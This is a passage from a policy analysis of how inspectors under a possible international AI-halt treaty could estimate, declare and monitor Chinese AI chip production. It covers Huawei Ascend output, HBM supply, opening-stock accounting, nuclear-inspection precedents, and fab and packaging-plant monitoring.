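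Price changes have since made the conversion from revenue to stacks less reliable. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 a gigabyte. The distributors presumably charge less than street dealers, but if their prices have risen at all, the same revenue means fewer stacks.

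Huawei's own memory purchases may also soon reveal less about how many chips it makes. It has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that Huawei has brought the chip forward to the first quarter of 2027.

The 950PR was the bigger surprise, because Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei got around the problem by dividing the work between two chips. When a model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory it uses. Then it writes the answer piece by piece, reading through its stored numbers again for each piece. Huawei uses the 950PR for the first step, where slow memory matters less, and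 the 950DT for the second.

### Why a treaty shouldn't define AI chips by their HBM

Counting HBM would miss the 950PRs entirely if Epoch AI is right about their memory. They make up half of Huawei's expected units for 2026 and about 380,000 of its 880,000 H100-equivalents. They could still be useful for training despite their slower memory, because they have the same logic dies as the 950DT and training, like prompt-reading, needs a lot of arithmetic per byte.

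Huawei describes the memory in both 950s as its own kind of HBM, but doesn't explain who makes it or how. Epoch AI disputes the label, on circumstantial but fairly strong evidence. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM. A purported photograph also shows memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI thinks they resemble LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, but says CXMT may have designed a hybrid. If a treaty used the term "HBM" without defining it, Huawei could call the same part HBM in its marketing and something else in its declaration.

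A more technical definition could also go out of date. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, describes a Huawei design with a 4,096-bit connection to the processor. The current international standard is 2,048 bits, so a treaty that copied the standard's specifications might not cover Huawei's design.

An HBM-based treaty would let through powerful processors with unusual memory. American export rules have the opposite weakness, because they ban sales of loose HBM to China but judge a finished package by its processor. According to Stan, one smuggler exploits this by having foreign packaging firms attach Korean HBM to processors too weak for any data centre to want. The packages go legally to Hong Kong, couriers carry them across the border, and workshops in China melt the solder and remove the memory. The cluster limits in Scher and colleagues' draft avoid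 both gaps for finished chips, but a treaty would also have to count loose dies and stacks.

Counting LPDDR instead wouldn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues say that an ordinary memory wafer holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer. On that basis, the memory for 750,000 950PRs would take only about 3 per cent of the wafers CXMT processes in a year. Nobody outside the company could distinguish those wafers from the ones used for phone and laptop memory. For these chips, logic dies and packaging limit output, rather than memory.

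### Packaging and teardowns

Packaging is a poor place for outsiders to count Ascend chips, even though every one passes through a packaging plant, whatever memory it uses. Nobody publishes a capacity figure for the lines that can assemble AI chips, and those lines also do other work. Tongfu, for example, helps CXMT package HBM as well as assembling processors. If the 950PR's memory sits as far from the logic as the photograph suggests, the chip may need a smaller interposer than the 910C or a different kind, so an estimate based on interposers would need a separate conversion rate for each model.

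A teardown of a single 950PR would settle the argument about its memory. Opening many chips could show what share contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply that three-quarters of this year's 950DTs should. If investigators bought 100 of them at random and found Chinese HBM in 75, the true share would probably lie between 66 and 84 per cent. The hardest step would be buying a random sample in China, which has already sanctioned one firm that does teardowns.

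Serial numbers could in principle give a total. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks, far more accurately than ordinary intelligence had. With *k* items in the sample and *m* as the highest serial number among them, the standard estimate is:

*Total ≈ m + m ÷ k − 1*

Estimating production from serial numbers works only if the maker numbers its products in order, and Huawei could easily scramble the sequence. An inspectorate could require sequential numbers, but it would then depend on Huawei to apply them honestly.

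### What buyers reveal

China's state-owned telecom operators publish tenders for AI servers, but private companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, don't have to. Adding up the public orders therefore gives a minimum, and even that total can count the same chips twice if a cloud company buys them and leases them to a second firm that announces its own project.

Single data centres are easier to check. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of 950DTs opened in November at a cost of 1 billion yuan. Reuters puts the price of a card, which includes the chip and its memory, above 250,000 yuan, so the budget could pay for at most 4,000. At the prices Huawei quoted in July, it might have bought 6,000. The real number must be lower because the money also had to cover the rest of the project.

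Plans are much weaker evidence of chip production than completed sites. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek wants to build a gigawatt-scale cluster with the chip. If each 950DT needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a gigawatt would power between 500,000 and a million chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 this year for all its customers. The plan is evidence of demand, so adding it to a production count would be a mistake.

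Shipments can also rise when production doesn't. According to a source quoted by Reuters, Iluvatar CoreX, one of Huawei's smaller rivals, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips. Some of those were chips Iluvatar had set aside for its own use.

### What company accounts reveal

Listed companies publish their revenue, and dividing revenue by price gives a rough number of chips. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) puts Biren's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $183.9 million, about twenty times that of a year earlier. If Biren's cards cost the same as a 950PR, that would be at most 15,000 to 21,000 cards, a tiny number compared with Huawei's total.

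Cambricon matters more. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company aims to more than triple its 2025 output to 500,000 chips, of which up to 300,000 would be its top models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, so rapid growth is believable, but the memory supply makes 500,000 doubtful. If Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM, the calculation above leaves about 350,000 stacks for everyone else, enough for fewer than 90,000 chips with four stacks each. Cambricon would need foreign HBM or another type of memory for most of its target. Tom's Hardware also reports a yield of about 20 per cent for Cambricon's largest dies.

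MetaX's output is even harder to estimate. Ma reports that its C600, a chip made entirely in China, entered mass production in May, but gives no quantity.

Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, and its published accounts don't separate out Ascend sales. Even if they did, the conversion would be difficult, because prices differ so much between models and change so quickly. At the prices Reuters reported, 10 billion yuan of revenue could mean any of the following:

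| Product | Price per card or board | Units for 10 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR, January 2026 | 60,000 yuan | 167,000 |
| 950PR, September 2026 | 80,000 yuan | 125,000 |
| 910C, September 2026 | 110,000 yuan | 91,000 |
| 950DT, September 2026 | 250,000 yuan | 40,000 |

Rising prices can make revenue grow much faster than output. Wang and colleagues report that in the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's average price rose by about 57 per cent and the amount of memory it shipped rose by 11 per cent. Its revenue therefore grew by 74 per cent.

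CXMT's filings are good evidence that it sold very little HBM in 2025. Ordinary memory brought in roughly 99 per cent of its $8.6 billion revenue that year, which leaves about $86 million for HBM and everything else. The filings can't confirm the increase that analysts expect for 2026, because CXMT's prospectus doesn't mention HBM at all.

### When two estimates agree

The match between Epoch AI's total and the Wall Street Journal's report is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR, so both figures partly reflect Huawei's intentions. The estimates of chips with Chinese HBM have a similar problem, because Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both use SemiAnalysis's model of CXMT. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged the number of HBM wafers, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

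Suppose two estimates are each uncertain by 40 per cent. If their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by about 28 per cent. If both errors come entirely from the same wafer figure, the average is still uncertain by 40 per cent, so the estimates' agreement is no reason to trust them more.

CXMT's filings, a random sample of teardowns and a physical count in data centres would be much closer to independent, since a mistake in one wouldn't carry over to the others. Counting buyers' chips also gives a minimum for production, while counting a scarce part gives a maximum if every chip needs the part and the analyst knows all its sources. Finding 400,000 Ascends made in 2026 would have been enough to show that the ceiling of 300,000 was wrong, and investigators could then have started looking for the unknown memory.

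Agreement among these checks would be weaker evidence against deliberate concealment, because they all follow chips through ordinary commerce. If the Chinese government took finished chips straight from a packaging plant and kept them out of the sales records, the buyers' orders and the company accounts could match perfectly and both be too low.

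## Declaring production and establishing the opening stock

Outside estimates depend on what Chinese companies happen to reveal. A halt regime could instead require China to declare the AI chips it makes and holds, and inspectors would check the declaration. Nuclear treaties already work this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, which inspectors then measure at the declared sites.

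Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would apply to the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and to testing, packaging and assembly, but it leaves the details to a future annex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two measures that would help to supply those details. Firms would document each time they transfer or store components along the supply chain, and inspectors would audit inventories at the fabs.

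### What a declaration would contain

The production steps suggest what to ask for.

| Item | What inspectors could compare it with | Why a firm might want it kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and their tools | Equipment makers' sales and service records | Shows which machines got past export controls |
| Monthly wafer starts by product | Machine logs, purchases of blank wafers | Shows how much each customer orders |
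| Die test results | Wafers started, dies sent for packaging | Gives away the yield |
| Memory received | Memory makers' shipping records | May identify smugglers |
| Chips packaged | Dies and memory used | Shows Huawei's output |
| Scrap | The discarded parts, if the plant keeps them | Gives away the yield |
| Serial numbers | Chips found in data centres | Little reason by themselves |
| Customers | Buyers' own records | May include military or security agencies |

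Yield is probably the most sensitive item, and China couldn't withhold it from inspectors, because anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out can calculate it. Rivals could use it to estimate Huawei's costs, and Washington to judge how well its export controls are working. Wafer starts by product are also sensitive, because SMIC makes chips for Huawei's competitors too, and a leak could show one customer what another is planning.

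Inspectors wouldn't need circuit designs, process recipes or the reasons particular dies failed, which is the information a rival foundry would most want. The inspectorate could also keep the detailed figures confidential and publish only totals. States have accepted comparable exposure before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

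The declaration should list plants by location, regardless of who owns them. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported on three plants meant to make AI chips for Huawei, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. Together they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Their ownership was uncertain, and Huawei denied planning any fabs of its own. A declaration that covered every plant owned by SMIC and Huawei could therefore be accurate and still omit all three.

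Tools in storage belong on the list too. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC has stockpiled considerable amounts of equipment and that CXMT bought several years' worth in 2024. If inspectors knew only about installed machines, they could not tell whether the rest had gone to a declared plant or an undeclared site.

### Why the first declaration is the hardest to check

Once inspectors have a reliable starting figure, they can update it with each new declaration:

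*Closing stock = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed*

Inspectors can observe every later change as it happens, but the opening stock comes from years when nobody outside the companies was counting. An error in it also carries forward. If China left 100,000 chips out of the first declaration, every later account could still balance, because those chips would never enter the calculation.

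Past losses are particularly hard to verify because inspectors would have no discarded packages to examine. Suppose Huawei assembled 1.75 million packages in 2024 and 2025. If 75 per cent worked, it finished about 1.31 million chips, which matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of its shipments. If 80 per cent worked, it finished 1.4 million, but it could declare the lower yield and write off the other 87,500 chips as scrap.

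The error might matter less over time, since Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years. But that lifetime presumably reflects heavy use and the arrival of better chips. Hidden chips could sit unused in a warehouse, and a halt might slow the development of better ones.

### What China would have to declare

The table gives rough figures for the main parts of Huawei's stock at the end of 2026, along with the foreign memory that other Chinese firms bought.

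| Part of the stock | Amount made or obtained | Estimated position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends shipped in 2024 | 507,000 | Finished chips, minus unknown failures |
| Ascends shipped in 2025 | About 800,000 | Finished chips, minus unknown failures |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips, some perhaps unsold |
| Dies from TSMC | More than 2.9 million | All used |
| Dies for the 910 series made in China in 2025 | 0.6 to 2.5 million | Between none and 1.9 million left |
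| Foreign HBM, Huawei's share | 10.4 million stacks | All used |
| Foreign HBM, other firms' share | 2.6 million stacks | No estimate |
| Unfinished chips | Enough for 0.6 to 1 million Ascends | Constantly replaced |

The finished Ascends total about 2.8 million, or roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents if a single-die 910B is half as fast as a 910C. Most are presumably in data centres, where the cluster register would cover them.

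Other companies' chips are harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 target for Cambricon that implies the company made fewer than about 167,000 chips in 2025. But JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get only 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC that year, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Smaller chips may explain part of the gap. Imported chips would also belong in the opening stock, though not in the production figures. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

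In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC dies by about June 2026, so it should be gone by now. But Huawei may still have plenty of similar dies from SMIC. The Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, and the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would contain another 860,000. If 80 per cent of packages worked, Huawei needed 3.5 to 3.8 million dies for all of these chips. TSMC supplied about 2.9 million, so SMIC must have made at least 600,000.

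Estimates differ on how many more it made. 3DTested reports that JP Morgan estimated Chinese plants would make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025, which would leave almost none in storage. SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 2.5 million would leave between 1.6 and 1.9 million, enough for 630,000 to 750,000 more 910Cs if Huawei could get the memory for them. These dies would be easy to hide, because 1.9 million of them would take up about a cubic metre without their trays.

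Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks of foreign memory to direct sales by Samsung. About 7 million stacks arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and the deadline for full compliance.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks. It then subtracts the memory for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks, which leaves 2.8 million at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's assumption about smuggled memory raises that number to 430,000.

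The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 90 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had 4.1 million left, enough for 410,000 chips before any smuggling. Analysts also disagree about when the stockpile ran out. SemiAnalysis expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used everything in 2026. In an earlier report, IFP thought that Huawei's stockpiled components might be enough for only about a million 910Cs in total. None of these analysts has inspected the stockpile. If Huawei kept back even 5 per cent of its 10.4 million stacks, it could make another 52,000 910Cs, or about 41,000 H100-equivalents.

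### Counting unfinished chips

A fab always contains wafers at different stages of production. The amount depends on how fast the plant works and how long each chip takes:

*Unfinished chips = chips finished per month × months from start to finish*

At 1.5 million chips a year, Huawei finishes 125,000 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascends. If so, the equivalent of 1 million chips is in production on any day. Using Epoch AI's five-month lag, the total is 625,000. Because output has been growing, the real figure at the end of 2026 is probably higher than either estimate.

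The two estimates could both be right because they start from different points. JP Morgan counts eight months from when SMIC starts a logic wafer, while Epoch AI counts five months from when a memory maker starts an HBM wafer. Inspectors would therefore need to count unfinished logic and unfinished memory separately.

3DTested divides JP Morgan's eight months into six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. With that split, SMIC and its packagers would hold enough logic for about 750,000 chips as wafers and another 250,000 as dies or partly assembled packages. TSMC usually takes 90 to 100 days for a comparable wafer and 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging, according to 3DTested.

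If all the chips were 950s, the range of yields considered earlier implies between 20,000 and 79,000 unfinished wafers. Fabs usually move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so inspectors would have between 800 and 3,200 boxes to count. That is manageable, but they couldn't tell how many good dies the wafers would produce, because nobody can fully test an unfinished die. The best solution is probably to record each wafer's identification number on the first day and wait for its test results. Part of the opening stock would then be provisional for about eight months, and inspectors would need live checks inside the plants to make sure no wafers disappeared in the meantime.

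Changes in production time could also mislead inspectors. If SMIC shortened production from eight months to five without starting more wafers, an extra 375,000 chips would come out during the change. Inspectors who knew how many wafers SMIC had started but still assumed eight months wouldn't expect those chips and might not notice if they went missing.

The opening stock also includes finished chips awaiting sale. Epoch AI adjusts its estimates for Nvidia and AMD using the inventories on the companies' balance sheets. Huawei publishes no such figure for Ascends, so it would have to declare its unsold chips and let inspectors count them in its warehouses.

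### Lessons from South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem with first declarations in the early 1990s. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. It did not admit until March 1993 that it had secretly built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

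The inspectors used old operating records from the enrichment plant to work out how much uranium it could have enriched, then compared the result with the declaration. In 1993, the IAEA concluded that the two were consistent. The verification took about two years and depended on a government that kept the records and let inspectors visit sites and talk to former staff.

Inspectors could also check declared production against a fab's machine logs. A lithography machine normally records which mask it used on which wafers, and each mask belongs to one product, so the logs should show how many Ascend wafers SMIC made. Test machines record which dies passed. Purchases of blank wafers, memory and packaging materials would give separate limits on output. To hide a large number of chips, SMIC, Huawei, the packagers and their suppliers would all have to change their records in matching ways. The Chinese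 government might be able to arrange that within China, but it couldn't alter the records of TSMC, Samsung or foreign toolmakers.

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. The inspectors had wiped surfaces inside the plant and sampled waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated.

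The IAEA then knew that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. It asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

The closest equivalent for chips would use identification numbers stored in the dies. Many modern chips carry a permanent code that shows which wafer they came from and their position on it. If Ascends have such codes, inspectors could read them in data centres and look them up in the declared test results. A working chip from an undeclared wafer would contradict the declaration, and so would a working die that the records listed as scrap. If 1 per cent of the chips in declared data centres had one of these problems, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

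This test would fail if China kept all the undeclared chips at undeclared sites. Plutonium leaves traces in a plant after someone removes it, but a fab has no residue that shows how many Ascends it once made. Inspectors also can't date chips the way they can date nuclear material, by its radioactive decay. The manufacturer can print any date on the package, and a chip that has never been switched on shows little sign of its age. Inspectors can measure the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind, but they can learn almost nothing from crushed dies about how many others worked.

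Chip inspectors would therefore depend more heavily on records than nuclear inspectors do. Even good records would cover only the plants China had declared. Baker notes that an early nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones.

### Keeping records before there is an agreement

If old records are the main evidence for the opening stock, there is a strong case for preserving them before negotiations begin. Scher and colleagues propose something close to this. They would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, including Huawei, and want governments to start tracking chips before an agreement takes effect. In the first stage of their plan, the United States and China would also exchange limited declarations. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly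 once they have the political will.

These proposals would use records and collect new ones, but they don't require fabs to keep the production data they already have. Sales records alone wouldn't be enough because they would miss loose dies, unfinished wafers and any chips that Huawei kept for itself. A rule to preserve data should also cover machine logs, die test results, packaging records and scrap.

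This may be urgent, even though companies already keep much of the data to trace defects and deal with complaints. They have little reason to falsify it while a treaty seems unlikely, which makes today's records valuable. Once Huawei expects inspectors, a gap in its files could be deliberate, and inspectors would have trouble telling a routine deletion from a cover-up.

SMIC could preserve its data without showing it to anyone. Each month, it could compute a cryptographic hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the logs, and deposit the code with a neutral institution. If China later joined an agreement, inspectors could check that the logs still matched the deposited codes. A match wouldn't prove that the original entries were true, but to deceive inspectors, SMIC would have had to falsify them years in advance, without knowing what inspectors would compare them with.

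The main risk is that companies asked to preserve these files might destroy them instead, if they thought inspectors would pass them to American prosecutors. Some of the files probably document how Huawei used shell companies to buy dies from TSMC and who supplied smuggled memory. IFP reported that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion over the dies, so the companies involved have good reason to fear disclosure.

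Other governments could start preserving records without Beijing. Taiwan could require TSMC to keep its records of the Huawei wafers, South Korea could do the same with Samsung's memory shipments, and the toolmakers' home countries could preserve installation and service logs. These records would help establish how many foreign dies and memory stacks reached China, though not how many are left. They would be much less help in counting the chips that SMIC makes with Chinese memory. Epoch AI's estimates imply that these are about two-thirds of the Ascends made in 2026, so each month of delay adds roughly 80,000 chips whose main records are in China.

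## Monitoring declared fabs and packaging plants

When counting began, SMIC would have thousands of unfinished wafers whose yield nobody could know yet, and it would start new ones every day, so inspectors would need to follow production as it happens. At declared plants, they could count the material each time it changes form or changes hands, and compare each count with the one before.

### Following a wafer from the fab to the finished chip

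Blank wafers normally arrive at a fab with an identification number engraved near the edge. The table follows one box of 25 Ascend 950 wafers until its dies become 950DTs, the version with HBM. It uses the higher of the two illustrative defect densities, 0.2 per square centimetre, and Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 per cent.

| Point in production | What inspectors count | How they could check it |
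|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers enter the fab | 25 wafers | Supplier's records, wafer numbers |
| Finished wafers leave the fab | 25 wafers, fewer if any break | Wafer numbers, a photograph of each |
| Dies are tested | 1,600 good, 1,975 bad | Copy of the test results, retests of a sample |
| Memory enters the packaging plant | 3,200 stacks | Memory maker's records, a count of trays |
| Finished chips leave | 640 chips | Final test results, serial numbers |
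| Failed packages go to scrap | 160 packages, with 320 dies and 640 stacks | Inspectors watch the destruction |

The die test matters most for an accurate count. A machine touches each die with fine needles, runs signals through it and records whether it passed. Without those results, inspectors would know only that 25 wafers had left the fab, which could become anywhere from about 230 to 960 chips at the yields considered earlier. Inspectors would need the pass or fail result for each die, but not its measured speed or the reason it failed. They would still have to watch for false yield reports.

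The number of wafer boxes and chips to monitor is manageable. If SMIC processes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, about 80 boxes leave its advanced lines each day. If Huawei made 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year, between 4 and 18 of those boxes would hold Ascend wafers, and packaging plants would ship about 4,100 finished Ascends a day.

Inspectors need to count scrap separately because a plant could hide chips by labelling them as scrap. A failed package can also contain a working die and several working memory stacks, and smugglers already recover memory from packages by melting the solder. For retired chips, Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and leave recording equipment running when they are away. The same procedure would work for production scrap. His alternative is to store old chips until they are obsolete, but this would work less well under a halt that also restricted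 chip research, because old chips would stay useful for longer. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses supervised destruction and bans the resale of salvaged parts without permission.

### What cameras, seals and serial numbers can prove

Cameras and seals are useful together if inspectors count the wafers in a box, seal it immediately and keep it on camera until it leaves the plant. The count is necessary because a camera above the loading dock would show only that a box had left, and a seal would show only whether anyone had opened it on the way.

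Nuclear inspectors already work this way on a large scale. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Each seal has its own number, so a plant can't simply replace a broken one. If every box from SMIC's advanced lines spent a week in transit and storage, inspectors would need about 560 seals in use at a time.

Custody records connect the counts at different plants. When SMIC sends a box to a packaging firm, both companies would record the box number, the seal number, the contents and the time. If the two records didn't match, inspectors would know which journey to investigate. Baker proposes monitoring the journeys with cameras and satellite positioning in the vehicles.

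Spot checks test whether the recorded chips exist. In the version Baker describes, inspectors choose identification numbers at random from the declared list, and the site has to show them the chips with those numbers. A warehouse might claim that it had just shipped any missing chips, so Baker proposes making each site hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on.

Printed serial numbers are easy to copy. Huawei could put the same number on two chips and send them to different sites, and each would pass a local inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge basic serial numbers too weak against a determined state. They prefer a secret key inside the chip, or a fingerprint based on tiny physical differences between circuits that no manufacturer can reproduce. They consider such identifiers highly feasible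 and expect them to take one to three years. However, Huawei would design the chip and could keep a copy of the key. A physical fingerprint would be safer if inspectors recorded it themselves at the packaging plant.

### What the draft treaty requires

Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft would have the coalition's technical body monitor production and track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. The article applies to plants that make AI chips or could make them, which would include all of SMIC's advanced lines, even any that make only phone processors today.

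If the technical body can't track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until the body approves the plant's monitoring. This gives China a strong reason to admit inspectors, since it would lose the legal right to produce the chips if it refused. A plant that closes or switches to other products stays under supervision until the body has overseen the change.

The rule is harder to apply to SMIC than to a plant that makes only AI chips. If SMIC refused monitoring and promised to make only phone processors, inspectors would have to look at its wafers to confirm that, so they would need much the same access that SMIC had refused. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that even a complete ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring of the plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity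 monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Those methods could work for a whole fab, but they could not confirm that a busy line had stopped making one product, and shutting the whole fab would also deprive Huawei of phone processors.

The draft also controls sales and transfers. Members could normally expect approval to trade finished chips with each other, as long as the technical body tracked the chips. Transfers of chipmaking machines would need the consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. This rule also covers transfers within a country, so, read literally, it would let Washington block SMIC from buying a machine from a Chinese toolmaker. That is one of many terms Beijing would probably want to change.

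The draft's unwritten annex would also have to define an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge a chip's function from the outside. They cite the IAEA as a precedent because it checks many kinds of material and equipment along a supply chain and advises plant designers on making inspection easier. Chinese firms are still building fabs, so an inspectorate could ask for a single shipping exit and a separate test area before construction begins.

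### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as "high", their top rating, and expect setup to take less than a year. Their version includes human inspectors, cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. They rate tracking raw materials and parts lower, at "medium", and expect it to take one to three years, because many of these may not be specific to AI. They also list custody records as a method, but leave the details of tracking production to later work. They assume that governments strongly want an agreement, so their ratings are of little use in predicting whether China would let anyone in.

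Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that six include some form of production tracking but only three include fab inspections. They expect tracking to remain effective even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips, because inspectors would follow each chip individually, while hidden data centres would become much harder to find. This is a good argument for counting chips where they are made. But their conclusion that production monitoring is feasible today relies, like that of Scher and colleagues, on foreign suppliers that the Ascend supply chain is meant to do without.

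*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), one of the three proposals with fab inspections, suggests that inspectors could work out a fab's largest possible output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. It also notes that the presence of extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, would show what chips a fab can make. Neither idea helps much at SMIC, which makes Ascends without extreme-ultraviolet machines and has capacity for at least four times the output that Epoch AI expects. The paper's suggestion of examining sample chips partway through production is more useful, because it would show what SMIC is actually making.

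Baker would attach instruments to the chipmaking machines, or to their power supply, to measure output. He would also compare the plant's purchases of materials with its declared production, and monitor everything that leaves. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines inside a declared fab by checking the building against its plans and searching for hidden rooms. A large diversion would succeed only if several of these checks failed at once. At SMIC, though, an instrument that counted wafers would give only the total for all products. It would also need to record which mask the machine had used, and inspectors would need to know which product each mask prints.

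*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deals mainly with a later stage, verifying what chips are computing once they are in a data centre. They think this isn't possible today but could be after five years of serious work, using special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. They also assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small sites. If they are right, a few thousand uncounted chips in scattered buildings could matter, and monitoring hardware wouldn't cover chips that inspectors didn't know about. An agreement built on their methods would therefore still need a reliable production count.

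### Telling AI chips from phone chips

SMIC uses the same process for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and its Ascend 910B AI chip. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), lists both among the company's 7-nanometre-class chips. Wafers for either product can pass through the same machines on the same day.

The HBM test suggested by Scher and colleagues can't work in a fab, because the memory is attached to the logic only at the packaging plant. They also suggest looking for units specialised for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI. This check is sound but needs care, since modern phone processors also have matrix units, though smaller ones.

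Size is the simplest clue at the fab. The lines between dies form a grid on the wafer, which is visible without a microscope.

| Product | Die area | Dies on a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | About 460 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | About 143 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | About 80 |

An inspector who saw about 143 large rectangles on a wafer declared as phone processors would know that the declaration was false. But die size doesn't always distinguish AI chips from other chips. Processors for ordinary servers and network switches can have large dies too. Huawei could also split an AI processor's design into smaller dies and connect them during packaging. Six dies the size of a phone processor have slightly more silicon than the two in a 950. A rule based only on size would give Huawei a reason to use that design, even if the extra connections made the chip slower or more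 expensive.

Layout is harder to disguise. An AI die repeats the same computing block many times over most of its surface. A phone processor divides its area among general-purpose cores, graphics, camera processing and often a modem. Inspectors could recognise these large regions without seeing individual circuits. The finest wires on SMIC's newest process are 32.5 nanometres apart. An image with a resolution of 10 micrometres would be about 300 times too coarse to show them but would still show blocks a millimetre wide.

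Inspectors would have to see the bare wafer, since a closed box or a production log wouldn't be enough. Upper layers of metal gradually cover the pattern, so they would get the clearest ordinary photograph partway through production, when the wafer is still among the machines that SMIC most wants to protect. Infrared light passes through silicon, so they could instead take an infrared photograph of the back of a finished wafer at the exit, but they would need to test this on real SMIC wafers before relying on it.

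The image should cover the whole wafer, because a fab can print more than one product on it. Every wafer should also be imaged, because opening a sample of boxes could miss a small, steady diversion. Suppose inspectors opened 300 boxes a month, an eighth of those leaving SMIC's advanced lines, and SMIC mislabelled one box of Ascend wafers each month. Inspectors would have a 12.5 per cent chance of finding the box in any given month and about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. Over that year, SMIC could divert enough dies for 7,700 to 11,500 chips. An automatic camera at the exit could photograph all 2,000 wafers a day and compare them with reference images for each declared product. Inspectors would then open boxes mainly to check the camera.

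### Where a plant ends

Inspectors can only monitor a plant's exits if they know which buildings belong to it. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One fab made advanced logic and was on the American list of restricted firms. The other officially ran only older processes and could still import many advanced tools. Patel and colleagues argue that the two share one continuous cleanroom and are effectively a single fab.

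If a treaty treated the two SMIC buildings as separate plants and monitored only one, SMIC could evade it by moving wafers across the bridge between them. It could start wafers in the monitored building, send them across for some of the steps and ship them from the other building, though inspectors might notice that those wafers had disappeared. It could also start wafers in the unmonitored building and use machines in the monitored one, and the monitored building's wafer accounts could still balance.

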